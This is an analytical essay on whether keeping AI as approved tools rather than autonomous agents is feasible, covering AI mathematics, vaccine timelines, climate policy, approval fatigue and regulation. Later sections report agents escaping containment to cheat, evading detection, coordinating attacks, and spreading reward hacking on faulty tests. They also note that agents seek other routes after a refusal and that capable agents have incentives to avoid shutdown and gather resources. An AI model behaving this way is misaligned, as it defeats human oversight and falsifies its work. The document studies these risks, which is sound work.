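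People had also solved all ten problems, but First Proof had selected only problems with human solutions, and the problems' authors had no 24-hour limit. Part of the agents' advantage was their ability to carry out tedious work. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that, in the June round, an AI system completed a proof using a strategy that the problem's authors had noticed but found too tedious to pursue.

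### Problems without a proof checker

Lean can reject a wrong proof without anyone having to understand it. An agent can use the rejection to find its mistake and try again, and a company can run thousands of attempts without hiring thousands of reviewers. Developers can also train models on such problems, because software can score millions of practice answers. Lean also helps people, as Tao's project showed, but they produce far fewer attempts for it to check.

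A mathematician must still confirm that the formal version matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026), because Lean would accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. When OpenAI released its 372 results, nobody had yet confirmed this for the ones with Lean proofs. A search can also go wrong before any proof begins. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

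Without Lean, checking is slow even in mathematics. Anthropic points out that people can need months or years to understand a new result well enough to trust it. First Proof's entrants write in ordinary prose, so in June the organizers had to bring paid experts together for two days to grade a handful of systems. One organizer, Lauren Williams, told Howlett that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task". In October the referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and they found the writing generally weak. An agent that produces more proofs than people can read may at first only give them more to check.

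A checked answer may also have little practical use. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because engineers already know what their simulations can and can't do. Mathematicians value the problem mainly for the ideas they expect to discover while solving it. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of those ideas. People may still find them in the new proofs, but they would have to read the proofs slowly, a step that Lean allowed the agents to skip.

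The agents' success should carry over best to the parts of hard problems that have fast, trustworthy tests, such as finding an error in outbreak-tracking software. It should carry over less well to drug discovery. Agents can propose 10,000 antibiotics as easily as 10,000 proofs, but most of the antibiotics will fail, and no program can yet reliably pick out the few that are safe and effective in patients. Identifying those takes laboratory tests and clinical trials, and the capacity to run them limits how many proposals are useful. Better toxicity predictions would help both people and agents by removing bad candidates earlier.

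People disagree about how to test whether a limit on farm antibiotics works. A simulation could score thousands of rules overnight, but the scores would be only as good as its assumptions. An agent searching for the highest score might choose a rule that scores well because the simulation underestimates smuggling, and a larger search would have more chances to exploit such errors. Epidemiologists and farmers might recognize the problem from experience. They would also have to decide how much extra cost to farmers is acceptable for each infection prevented, which a proof checker can't determine.

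## What holds up progress on pandemics, climate change and AI risk

AI agents could prove theorems within days partly because they didn't have to wait for a patient's immune system to respond or a parliament to vote. Work on civilization's hardest problems involves a lot of this kind of waiting. Faster thinking directly shortens only the time spent thinking, so the agents' advantage on each problem depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking.

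### The speed-up formula

Let f be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, such as designing a vaccine or drafting a law, and let s be the number of times faster the thinking becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes f/s and everything else still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. In 1967 he pointed out that speeding up one part of a program achieves little if the computer spends most of its time on the rest.

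Suppose thinking becomes 100 times faster. If thinking takes up 20% of a project's time, the project goes only about 1.25 times faster (1/(0.8 + 0.002)). If it takes up 90%, the project goes about 9 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.009)). With infinitely fast thinking, the first figure would still be about 1.25, and the second would rise only to 10.

The same formula can compare a group of people with agents. For illustration, the table uses a 5-fold speedup in thinking for a group with good tools and a 100-fold speedup for agents, both relative to an unaided group.

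| Share of time spent thinking | Group's speed-up | Agents' speed-up | Extra time the group needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 | 5% |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.98 | 19% |
| 90% | 3.57 | 9.17 | 157% |

These calculations don't account for reorganizing the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that can move money from tasks that have become cheap to tasks that still slow it down. In this model, if machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, research goes 2.25 times faster, compared with 1.5 times under the simple formula with f = 1/3.

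Jones finds that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of research tasks, progress could be at most 4 times faster. If it took over 90%, progress could be up to 225 times faster. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design but possibly modest ones in drug development, where much of the work is experiments.

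### From a genome to a vaccine

COVID-19 vaccines are a good test because their developers all started from the same viral genome, which Chinese scientists published on January 11, 2020. The table shows the timeline for the vaccine made by the US company Moderna. The dates come from the fact-checking site Gigafact, the health information service Health Desk, and Flagship Pioneering, the investment company that founded Moderna.

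| Date | Stage | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna settles on a design | 2 |
| February 7 | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| February 24 | Moderna ships the batch | 44 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| April 16 | A US agency awards up to $483 million for development | 96 |
| May 1 | Moderna and the manufacturer Lonza announce a plan for up to a billion doses a year | 111 |
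| May 12 | US regulators allow the second phase of trials | 122 |
| December 18 | US regulators authorize emergency use | 342 |
| January 6, 2021 | EU regulators authorize the vaccine | 361 |

The design took two of the 342 days before US authorization, so an agent that produced it instantly would have saved two days. People also had to think about how to run the trials, set up production and interpret the results. If all this thinking took 20% of the time, which is probably an overestimate, agents that did it instantly would have cut the 342 days to 274, and the group in the earlier example would have cut them to 287.

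If infections double every week, a delay of only 13 days more than triples the number of new infections each day. According to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the virus's genome appeared, and countries had recorded 1.6 million deaths by then. CEPI is an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics.

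Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because scientists had already spent decades studying coronaviruses and developing vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. That research also shortened the laboratory work. As Gigafact explains, manufacturers of mRNA vaccines don't have to produce the weakened viruses or proteins used in traditional vaccines. Research done years before an emergency can therefore save a lot of time when one occurs.

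CEPI estimates that combining the best practices from COVID-19 would bring a similar vaccine to authorization in 250 to 300 days, including full trials of whether it prevents disease. To do it in 100 days, researchers would need prototype vaccines against related viruses ready beforehand. They would then spend about five weeks adapting one to the new virus and eight weeks testing it. Regulators would take another week to approve it for the people at highest risk, based on trial participants' immune responses, before anybody knew how well it prevented disease. Modelling from Imperial College London suggests that meeting the 100-day target could have saved 8 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

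The immune response alone normally takes 14 to 21 days to observe in full, and thinking faster doesn't speed it up. Researchers might find earlier signs of protection, and agents could help them look. Agents could also speed up the design of prototypes for many families of viruses. A slower human group could do this design work between outbreaks, and its slowness would lead to more deaths only if the next pandemic came before it finished.

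Other preparations depend more on money and organization. CEPI wants a permanent network of trial sites, and factories that can switch to a new vaccine within days. It blames poor coordination and a lack of emergency funding for significant manufacturing delays and very unequal access to vaccines during COVID-19. According to CEPI's *Our impact*, COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines, eventually delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries. Health workers then had to reach people, who had to agree to be vaccinated.

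### Climate policy after the ideas exist

Solar power and lithium-ion batteries became roughly 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, but governments have been much slower to adopt policies that would replace fossil fuels. Ireland risks billions of euros in fines for missing its EU climate targets, according to *At a glance* (Semple, 2025), a briefing for the Irish parliament. The briefing's remedies include a better electricity grid, a faster switch to electric vehicles and changes in farming, all of which Ireland can start without waiting for an invention.

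France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate reached a similar conclusion. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 randomly chosen people worked out how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. IDDRI, a French think tank on sustainable development, says inventing solutions was not the main task. The members began by asking experts and interest groups which measures people were already debating, and often wanted to know why governments hadn't applied the most ambitious ones.

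The convention made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to put them to parliament or a referendum, or to apply them directly, "without filters". He then rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a 4% tax on dividends. In February 2021, as Modern Ghana reported, the government counted 75 proposals as implemented and 71 as under way. About 40 were in its climate and resilience bill, and others were in decrees or the budget. Parliament weakened parts of the bill before agreeing on the final version that July. The IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France* dates the law's adoption to August.

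Outside analysts were stricter. The consultancy Carbone 4 found that the government had adopted 18 of the 149 proposals unchanged, 105 only in part and 26 not at all. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the proposals and another 51% in modified form. That is more than people generally assume, but well below what Macron promised. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed proposals. An AI tool might therefore help a little by turning a citizen's idea into a draft law, although the detail may not be why the government chose those proposals.

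In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 people spent two weekends on climate change in late 2017 and made 13 recommendations. Hamilton (2025), in *From Process to Outcomes*, traced what happened to each one and judged that a parliamentary committee accepted at least part of 11. The committee rejected a rule to spend twice as much on new public transport as on new roads, but the government adopted it in 2020 after the Green Party joined the coalition. Two of the assembly's main ideas became law: a stronger climate council, which now proposes limits on national emissions, and a carbon tax that rises every year, to €100 a tonne by 2030.

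Most of the other recommendations repeated existing policy. Hamilton found only one new idea from the assembly that became policy, the transport rule, and only one case where the assembly changed leaders' minds. The prime minister had wanted to return carbon tax revenue to households as a payment, but the assembly persuaded the government to reserve it for climate measures and help for poorer households. In this case, better thinking about the policy's design probably made it easier to accept.

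It did not settle the conflict over farming, which produced about a third of Ireland's emissions. The assembly proposed taxing these emissions, but the committee rejected the tax. Most of the opposition came from politicians with rural voters, and some of these politicians argued that the assembly had included too few farmers. Their objection may have been sincere, convenient or both, but it would have been just as strong if AI agents had written the proposal in a minute.

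The assembly's climate sessions lasted 26 hours, and the resulting climate law took effect about three years and eight months later. We can't calculate f from these figures, because experts and officials spent much more time thinking than those 26 hours. But the gap includes a general election and the eight months before parliament set up its committee. Adopted policies also took time to carry out. In 2022, the transport minister admitted that the government had been "very slow" in delivering its transport rule.

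*Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review by the British research center CAST, concludes that national assemblies appear to have had limited influence, perhaps because governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their policymaking. The Government of Ireland's *Government publishes response to recommendations of the Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* reports that over 90% of a later assembly's 159 recommendations have been implemented or are in progress, though a recommendation can remain in progress for years.

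Agreement between countries is even slower. At a hearing in France's National Assembly, a member reminded the environment minister, Monique Barbut, that she had called the result of the 2025 UN climate conference "an agreement without ambition".

Research could reduce the need for international agreement. A country that can buy clean steel or hydrogen for less than the polluting kind has little to gain by refusing to switch. In 2024, clean hydrogen cost far more than forecasters had expected, so much remains to be invented. Agents may do this research much faster than people, although engineers would still have to build and test the equipment.

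### Research and agreement on AI risk

In technical work on AI risk, researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when a system is pursuing something else. They do most of this on computers, so by Jones's reasoning it should speed up more like software design than like drug development.

Suppose this research would take unaided people ten years, 90% of it spent thinking. At the speeds assumed earlier, agents would finish in about 13 months and the group in almost three years. If companies were going to build a dangerous system in two years, only the agents would finish in time.

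But thinking may take up less than 90% of the time. Training a large model can take months of computing, and people may need a long time to check a result, since no proof checker can confirm that an AI system's goals are harmless. If thinking takes only half of the time, agents would need five years and the group six, so both would miss a two-year deadline. Agents could also bring the deadline closer by speeding up the development of more powerful AI.

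The rest of the work is getting companies and governments to agree. For example, two countries might consider a limit on the computing power anyone can use to train AI. Engineers would have to work out how inspectors could find a hidden data center, and agents could help with that. Each government would then have to decide whether it trusted the inspections and what it was willing to give up. A company that expects to win the AI race has less reason to accept a limit than one that is behind, and faster analysis won't change its interests.

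If reaching such an agreement takes ten years and thinking is 20% of the work, a human group with AI tools finishes less than five months after autonomous agents would have. Research and negotiation also affect each other. A reliable test for dangerous AI would give governments something specific to regulate, and an agreement that delayed dangerous systems would give slower researchers more time.

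### Could agents shorten the waiting too?

So far, the calculations have treated everything except thinking as fixed. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* challenges this assumption. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They accept the arithmetic and illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. But they argue that more intelligent minds could also learn more from each experiment, run faster experiments, and run more of them at once.

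AI agents could speed up a project much more if they also shortened the work that isn't thinking. If thinking takes 20% of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project goes about 1.25 times faster. If agents also halve the time everything else takes, it goes about 2.5 times faster. Making their thinking another 100 times faster instead would add almost nothing.

The response to COVID-19 shows that people can shorten these stages as well. CEPI lists 37 innovations that helped, including combining several trial phases, starting production before the results were in, and having regulators review data as they arrived. Governments and companies did this without autonomous agents, largely by spending money and accepting financial risk. Human groups with AI tools could do the same.

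Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, usually succeed but are slow. Researchers can test these drugs on rats whose bones respond much as people's do, so almost 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so each final-stage trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and takes three to five years. A trial can cost up to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

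Researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures, if regulators accept that it predicts them. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get this measure accepted, and blames the delay on data scattered among companies, weak funding and an unclear approval process. Agents could analyze the data quickly once companies agreed to share them. Agents can also draft applications and match patients to trials, but Teslo expects only small savings from this without regulatory reform. Teslo's argument is based on past trials, so it can't rule out that agents will find better shortcuts.

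Better drug candidates would still help, even if each trial took just as long. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, so developers need about ten candidates for each success. At a 20% success rate, they would need about five. This gain would come from choosing better candidates rather than thinking faster, and narrow tools that predict toxicity or protein shapes could provide some of it. But Teslo points out that AI learns mostly from cell and animal data, and will need more data from human trials to make such predictions reliable.

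The evidence that agents can speed up negotiation is weaker. An AI mediator can write a statement in seconds, but the AI facilitators that Parisi and colleagues tested in 2026 didn't significantly increase agreement, even among people with none of their own money at stake. Physical work is often delayed by the need for permission too. Teslo gives the example of London, which has a housing shortage although builders have known how to build homes for centuries. Planning rules and objections from neighbors hold up construction. They could also delay a power line that agents had designed and robots were ready to build.

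Amodei accepts many of these limits. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five, and *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, summarizes them. Experiments take time, some necessary data don't exist yet, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws can't be changed. Better thinking can get around some of these limits, as it did with mRNA vaccines, but nobody knows how many.

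Some delays also protect people. Organizers of a clinical trial need time to explain the risks to volunteers, who can refuse to take part. An AI agent with enough authority could impose a farm tax in an afternoon, but only by denying farmers the chance to oppose it. Negotiations between governments with conflicting interests can also end quickly if one side is forced to give in, but that side may then try to evade the agreement.

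### When a slower group loses little

A human group loses little by being slower than AI agents when most of the time is spent waiting, agents can't shorten the wait, and a few extra weeks do little harm. This is true of a five-year trial of an osteoporosis drug, and probably of an international limit on farm antibiotics. Governments might argue about the limit for years, so it hardly matters whether experts take a day or a month to draft it. Being slower matters much more in technical AI research with a close deadline, or in the search for cheaper clean technologies. In a fast-growing epidemic, even a small delay can cause many deaths.

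These answers could change as institutions improve. Suppose thinking takes 20% of the time needed to produce a vaccine, and reforms to trials and manufacturing cut the other 80% to a quarter. Thinking then takes up half of the remaining time, and the group's delay relative to agents rises from 5% to 19%. The gap is the same number of days, but it makes up a larger share of the wait for a vaccine, and further reforms to trials and manufacturing can't remove it.

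## Whether people would keep to tools when agents are available

Using AI tools instead of agents may delay a vaccine by only a few days, but a company that does without agents can lose its customers to a rival. A tool-only approach therefore has to survive competition, even on problems where tools would do almost as well. Critics have long doubted that it could, and by December 2026 there was plenty of evidence about what people do when they can choose between tools and agents.

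### Why agents might win

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will earn more and become more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument for agents rests on Amdahl's law. A person who has to approve every action soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a trading program and its human overseer each spend one second on a decision. Removing the overseer doubles the speed. If a better program needs only a hundredth of a second and the overseer still needs one, removing the overseer makes decisions 101 times faster. The gain from removing people grows as software improves, and may eventually justify using an agent that makes more mistakes. Gwern adds that people usually want a result more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to reach a destination, and might be happy to let the car drive itself there.

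Agents may also become more intelligent because they can choose what to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest dose of an antibiotic that kills a strain of bacteria, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 milligrams. They may need a thousand or more tests to find it to within a milligram if they test random doses, but only ten if they always test the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict moves from human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that those games lacked.

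Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can answer questions and do nothing else. The proof assumes the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how far behind a tool would be. A tool could propose each of the ten doses and leave a technician to test them. A minute spent approving each test adds almost no delay if the bacteria take a night to grow, but it takes up nearly all the time if the experiment is code that runs in a millisecond. Much of the intelligence argument is therefore about speed, and it is strongest where a computer can run the experiments by itself.

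That fits the record since 2024, because agents have advanced furthest in software and mathematics, where they can quickly test their own work. Language models fit the argument less neatly, because they get much of their knowledge from predicting text they didn't choose. But companies then train them to complete tasks. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, this training tends to make models behave more like agents, and companies also build agents deliberately because customers want them.

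### What a good planner already contains

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky mainly argued that building a tool capable of finding good plans already requires solving the hard problem. No program can list every possible way to cure a disease and score each one. A general planning tool would need a model of the world, a way to invent promising plans, an understanding of what the user wants and a way to explain its answer. An agent needs most of the same parts, so making either one safe takes similar skills.

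A tool can also cause trouble just by answering questions, because its answers can influence events. Suppose developers train a tool to make predictions that come true. It predicts that a treaty will fail, so the government using it stops negotiating, and the treaty fails as a result.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders, all without asking anyone. Programmers include a step for human advice only where it is worth the delay. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge, because it is one of the person's most useful resources.

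Language models are evidence for Yudkowsky's main point, because a company that has built a strong assistant has already done most of the work of building an agent. That makes it harder to keep to tools alone.

### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler was more hopeful. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that many AI services could together do everything people expect of AGI. Each would have a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a molecule. One service would be to develop new services, so the collection could keep growing. In medical research, some systems would model cells and others would compare proposals, while regulators, doctors and patients kept their roles. Separate systems could also check one another's work.

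Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, but not strategic ones. A missile defense system that waits for a person may lose, so armies will let AI control it. Choosing a strategy is less urgent, and a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options for people to choose from. People can also decide beforehand how a system should respond to an emergency. Drexler thinks senior leaders will want to keep authority over strategy and can do so without falling behind competitors.

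Part of this proposal has not held up. A single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, so developers did not need to assemble hundreds of separate services to get broad ability. The distinction between tactics and strategy has held up better. OpenAI's mathematicians, for example, chose the problems and directed the work, while their agents did most of the searching.

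Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks, so they fit Aguirre's broad category of Tool AI but not Karnofsky's narrower one. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects somebody to build AGI "unless actively prevented", so even in his model, useful services wouldn't be enough to keep people from building it.

### How much people delegate

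Programmers have taken up agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Some of the increase may come from differences between the two samples.

The trend in general use is less clear. Anthropic's Economic Index counts a use of its Claude models as automation if the person hands over the task, and as augmentation if the person and the model work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of business use through its programming interface, which connects Claude to companies' own software, and about half of use on its chat site. By February 2026, augmentation on the chat site had risen from 52% to 53% of conversations, according to PPC Land. Anthropic found that augmentation had also risen slightly in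 business traffic.

These figures contradict the idea that people delegate everything as soon as they can. But they measure shares of use, and an agent may work for hours on a single request, so the amount of delegated work could multiply while its share of requests stayed the same.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Anthropic sells agents, so it isn't a typical workplace, but the researchers think it could show where others are heading.

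### When there is too much to approve

One compromise would be to allow agents but have a person approve each action. This is difficult because agents can take so many actions. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each request could handle 240 in an eight-hour day. An agent that made one request a minute around the clock would make 1,440 a day, enough to occupy six reviewers.

Keeping up with large teams of agents would take far more people. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 90,000 hours. About 3,000 people working eight hours a day could have kept up, if two minutes were enough to judge a message about advanced mathematics.

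Even in ordinary office work, agents write more than people can comfortably read. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

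Many people approve agents' requests without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. Such a high rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

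Keeping the human reviewers alongside the checker would hardly have helped. The checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the reviewers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had none of their own files to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. But other researchers have found similar habits. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. Their code reviews could miss harm from those actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished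 code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but one would hope for the most care from these two groups.

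Users also can't judge some requests from what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of running a setup script, which looks routine even though the script could contain any instructions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines more than growing trust. It also notes that agents often look for another route after a refusal. Someone who objects to the purpose of an action may have to refuse several requests.

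In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new coding sessions on its individual and team plans. Business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, but this may be because busier teams are more likely to adopt it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that have users approve or reject a whole plan at once, group related actions, or interrupt only when an agent tries to leave a restricted area. If each plan covers 500 actions and takes 20 minutes to examine, a reviewer can approve 24 plans a day, covering 12,000 actions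 instead of 240.

Having people approve a plan while the system chooses the steps resembles Drexler's division between strategy and tactics, and it may be the most control that busy people will exercise. But a system that chooses its own steps, even within an approved plan, is strictly an agent, so allowing it would partly abandon the tool-only rule.

### Rules that could keep AI a tool

Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Keeping people to tools in the long term would therefore require rules that make agents unprofitable or unavailable.

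Aguirre's main proposal in *Keep the Future Human* is a cap on computing power, enforced partly by security mechanisms built into chips. A cap can limit how capable a system becomes, but it doesn't distinguish tools from agents. A limit on training wouldn't stop anyone from using existing models as agents. A limit on running models could prevent a company from using 10,000 agents at once, but it might also stop the company from offering an assistant to millions of people. Caps also weaken as programmers find more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a system halves every year, a system that now needs eight times the legal limit will fall within it in three years.

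Powerful models that anyone can download are another problem. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing them because users can remove their safeguards. Users could just as easily add the software that turns an assistant into an agent.

Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, even if they were careful. Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a company that has to pay for it should sell the tool.

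Liability works less well for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells an agent with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $10 million, so it would still gain by selling the agent if that added $50 million a year in profit. Liability also rewards companies for preventing accidents, whether or not people stay in control. If automatic checkers catch more dangerous commands than human reviewers do, liability could encourage companies to replace the reviewers.

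Governments, hospitals and universities could also insist on buying systems like *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing. By default, its agents can freely read logs and edit files in a user's project, but they need permission for more consequential actions, such as changing files elsewhere or starting a large computation. The platform also has an autopilot setting in which agents need no confirmation, so buyers would have to forbid its use. Such purchases could sustain a market for tools, but private companies could still buy agents.

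### If one company or country defects

A national law, if enforced, could stop a company from using agents to gain an advantage over domestic rivals. Foreign companies and governments would be harder to stop. Whether a government would defect depends partly on how dangerous it thinks agents are.

Suppose it values staying with tools at 0, leading the world with agents it controls at 10, and losing control of them at −100. If p is the chance of losing control, building the agents has an expected value of

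10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

This is positive if p is below about 9%, so a government that puts p at 3% would build agents and one that puts it at 20% would not. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differed more than sevenfold, so two governments could easily disagree about p.

Aguirre argues that defectors would gain nothing by winning the race. *Keep the Future Human* describes an AGI race between the United States and China as deciding "which nation superintelligence gets first", since neither country could control it. If leaders believed this, each would have a reason to stop even if the other carried on. But the argument applies only to AGI. Companies already use the more limited agents of 2026 at a profit, so a ban on those would be much more tempting to break.

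How much other countries lost would depend on what the defector did with its agents. Other countries might even benefit from a medicine the agents invented, but the defector could gain a large lead in cyberattacks or AI research, where computers do most of the work.

Aguirre would prepare for such threats with a government program on the scale of the Apollo program. Instead of AGI, it would develop secure software, chips with built-in controls, and mathematical proofs that features such as an off-switch work. Drexler similarly thinks a well-prepared world could withstand hostile agents that appeared later. Both approaches depend on having time to prepare. Drexler also assumes that the defenders have AI services at a superintelligent level, which may be more powerful than Aguirre would allow.

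Countries could more easily enforce an agreement to limit computing power than one to limit autonomy. Inspectors could look for large data centers and count the chips inside. They would need the software's internal records to learn whether people had approved what it did, and even a complete record of approvals wouldn't show that anyone had read the requests.

The commitments companies made in 2026 are much weaker than any of these rules. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This was part of a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. None of these steps limits computing power or requires a person to approve what an AI system does.

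The auditors could still provide some of the expertise a binding rule would need. For example, they could check how often a company's employees review their agents' actions, if the company keeps records. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

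## What safety a tool-only path would gain, and what dangers would remain

Limiting AI systems to being tools would be difficult and expensive, so whether it is worth trying depends on how much harm it would prevent. Some dangers arise only when an AI system acts on its own, while others require only a capable system and someone willing to misuse it.

### What each hazard needs

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three parts: goals, freedom to act and intelligence. It claims that people could lose control only of a system that has all three, so removing any one would prevent most disasters from loss of control. A protein predictor, for example, is very good at one task, but it pursues no goal and takes no actions.

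Suppose an AI agent is trying to cure a disease. It can't succeed if somebody switches it off, and it would probably succeed sooner with more money and computers. Avoiding shutdown and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent might do both without being asked. A tool could still suggest these steps, but a person would have to carry them out.

| Hazard | What it needs | Effect of having people decide and act |
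|---|---|---|
| People lose control of an AI system | Lasting goals, freedom to act and general competence | Much less likely |
| An AI system gathers resources for itself | Lasting goals, freedom to act and general competence | Much less likely |
| Errors multiply before anyone notices | Freedom to act | Less likely, if people check |
| AI manipulates its users | Skill at persuasion, and a goal from the system or whoever controls it | Little change |
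| Criminals or hostile states misuse AI | A competent system and a harmful user | Some protection |
| A few people gain too much power | A competent system under their control | Some protection |
| Many people make the same mistake | Wide use of one model | Little change |
| People lose skills | Heavy reliance on AI | Little change if tools do most of the thinking |

Errors can multiply even when a system has no bad goals. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions an hour and one in 10,000 is harmful. If nobody notices for a day, it does 24 harmful things. A person who takes 240 actions a day and is ten times as error-prone does something harmful about once every four days. The slower human pace offers less protection if people approve an AI system's actions without reading them, as they often do.

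Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped the systems meant to contain them so they could cheat on tasks, and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated to pursue goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. An assistant that only answered questions couldn't have done this by itself.

Bengio traces such behavior to training. Models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals, and then developers reward them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Companies train general assistants in much the same way. A tool-only rule that permitted assistants would therefore remove their autonomy but might leave unintended goals in place.

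### Cheating that spreads among agents

In groups of agents, one agent's bad behavior can also spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

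When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

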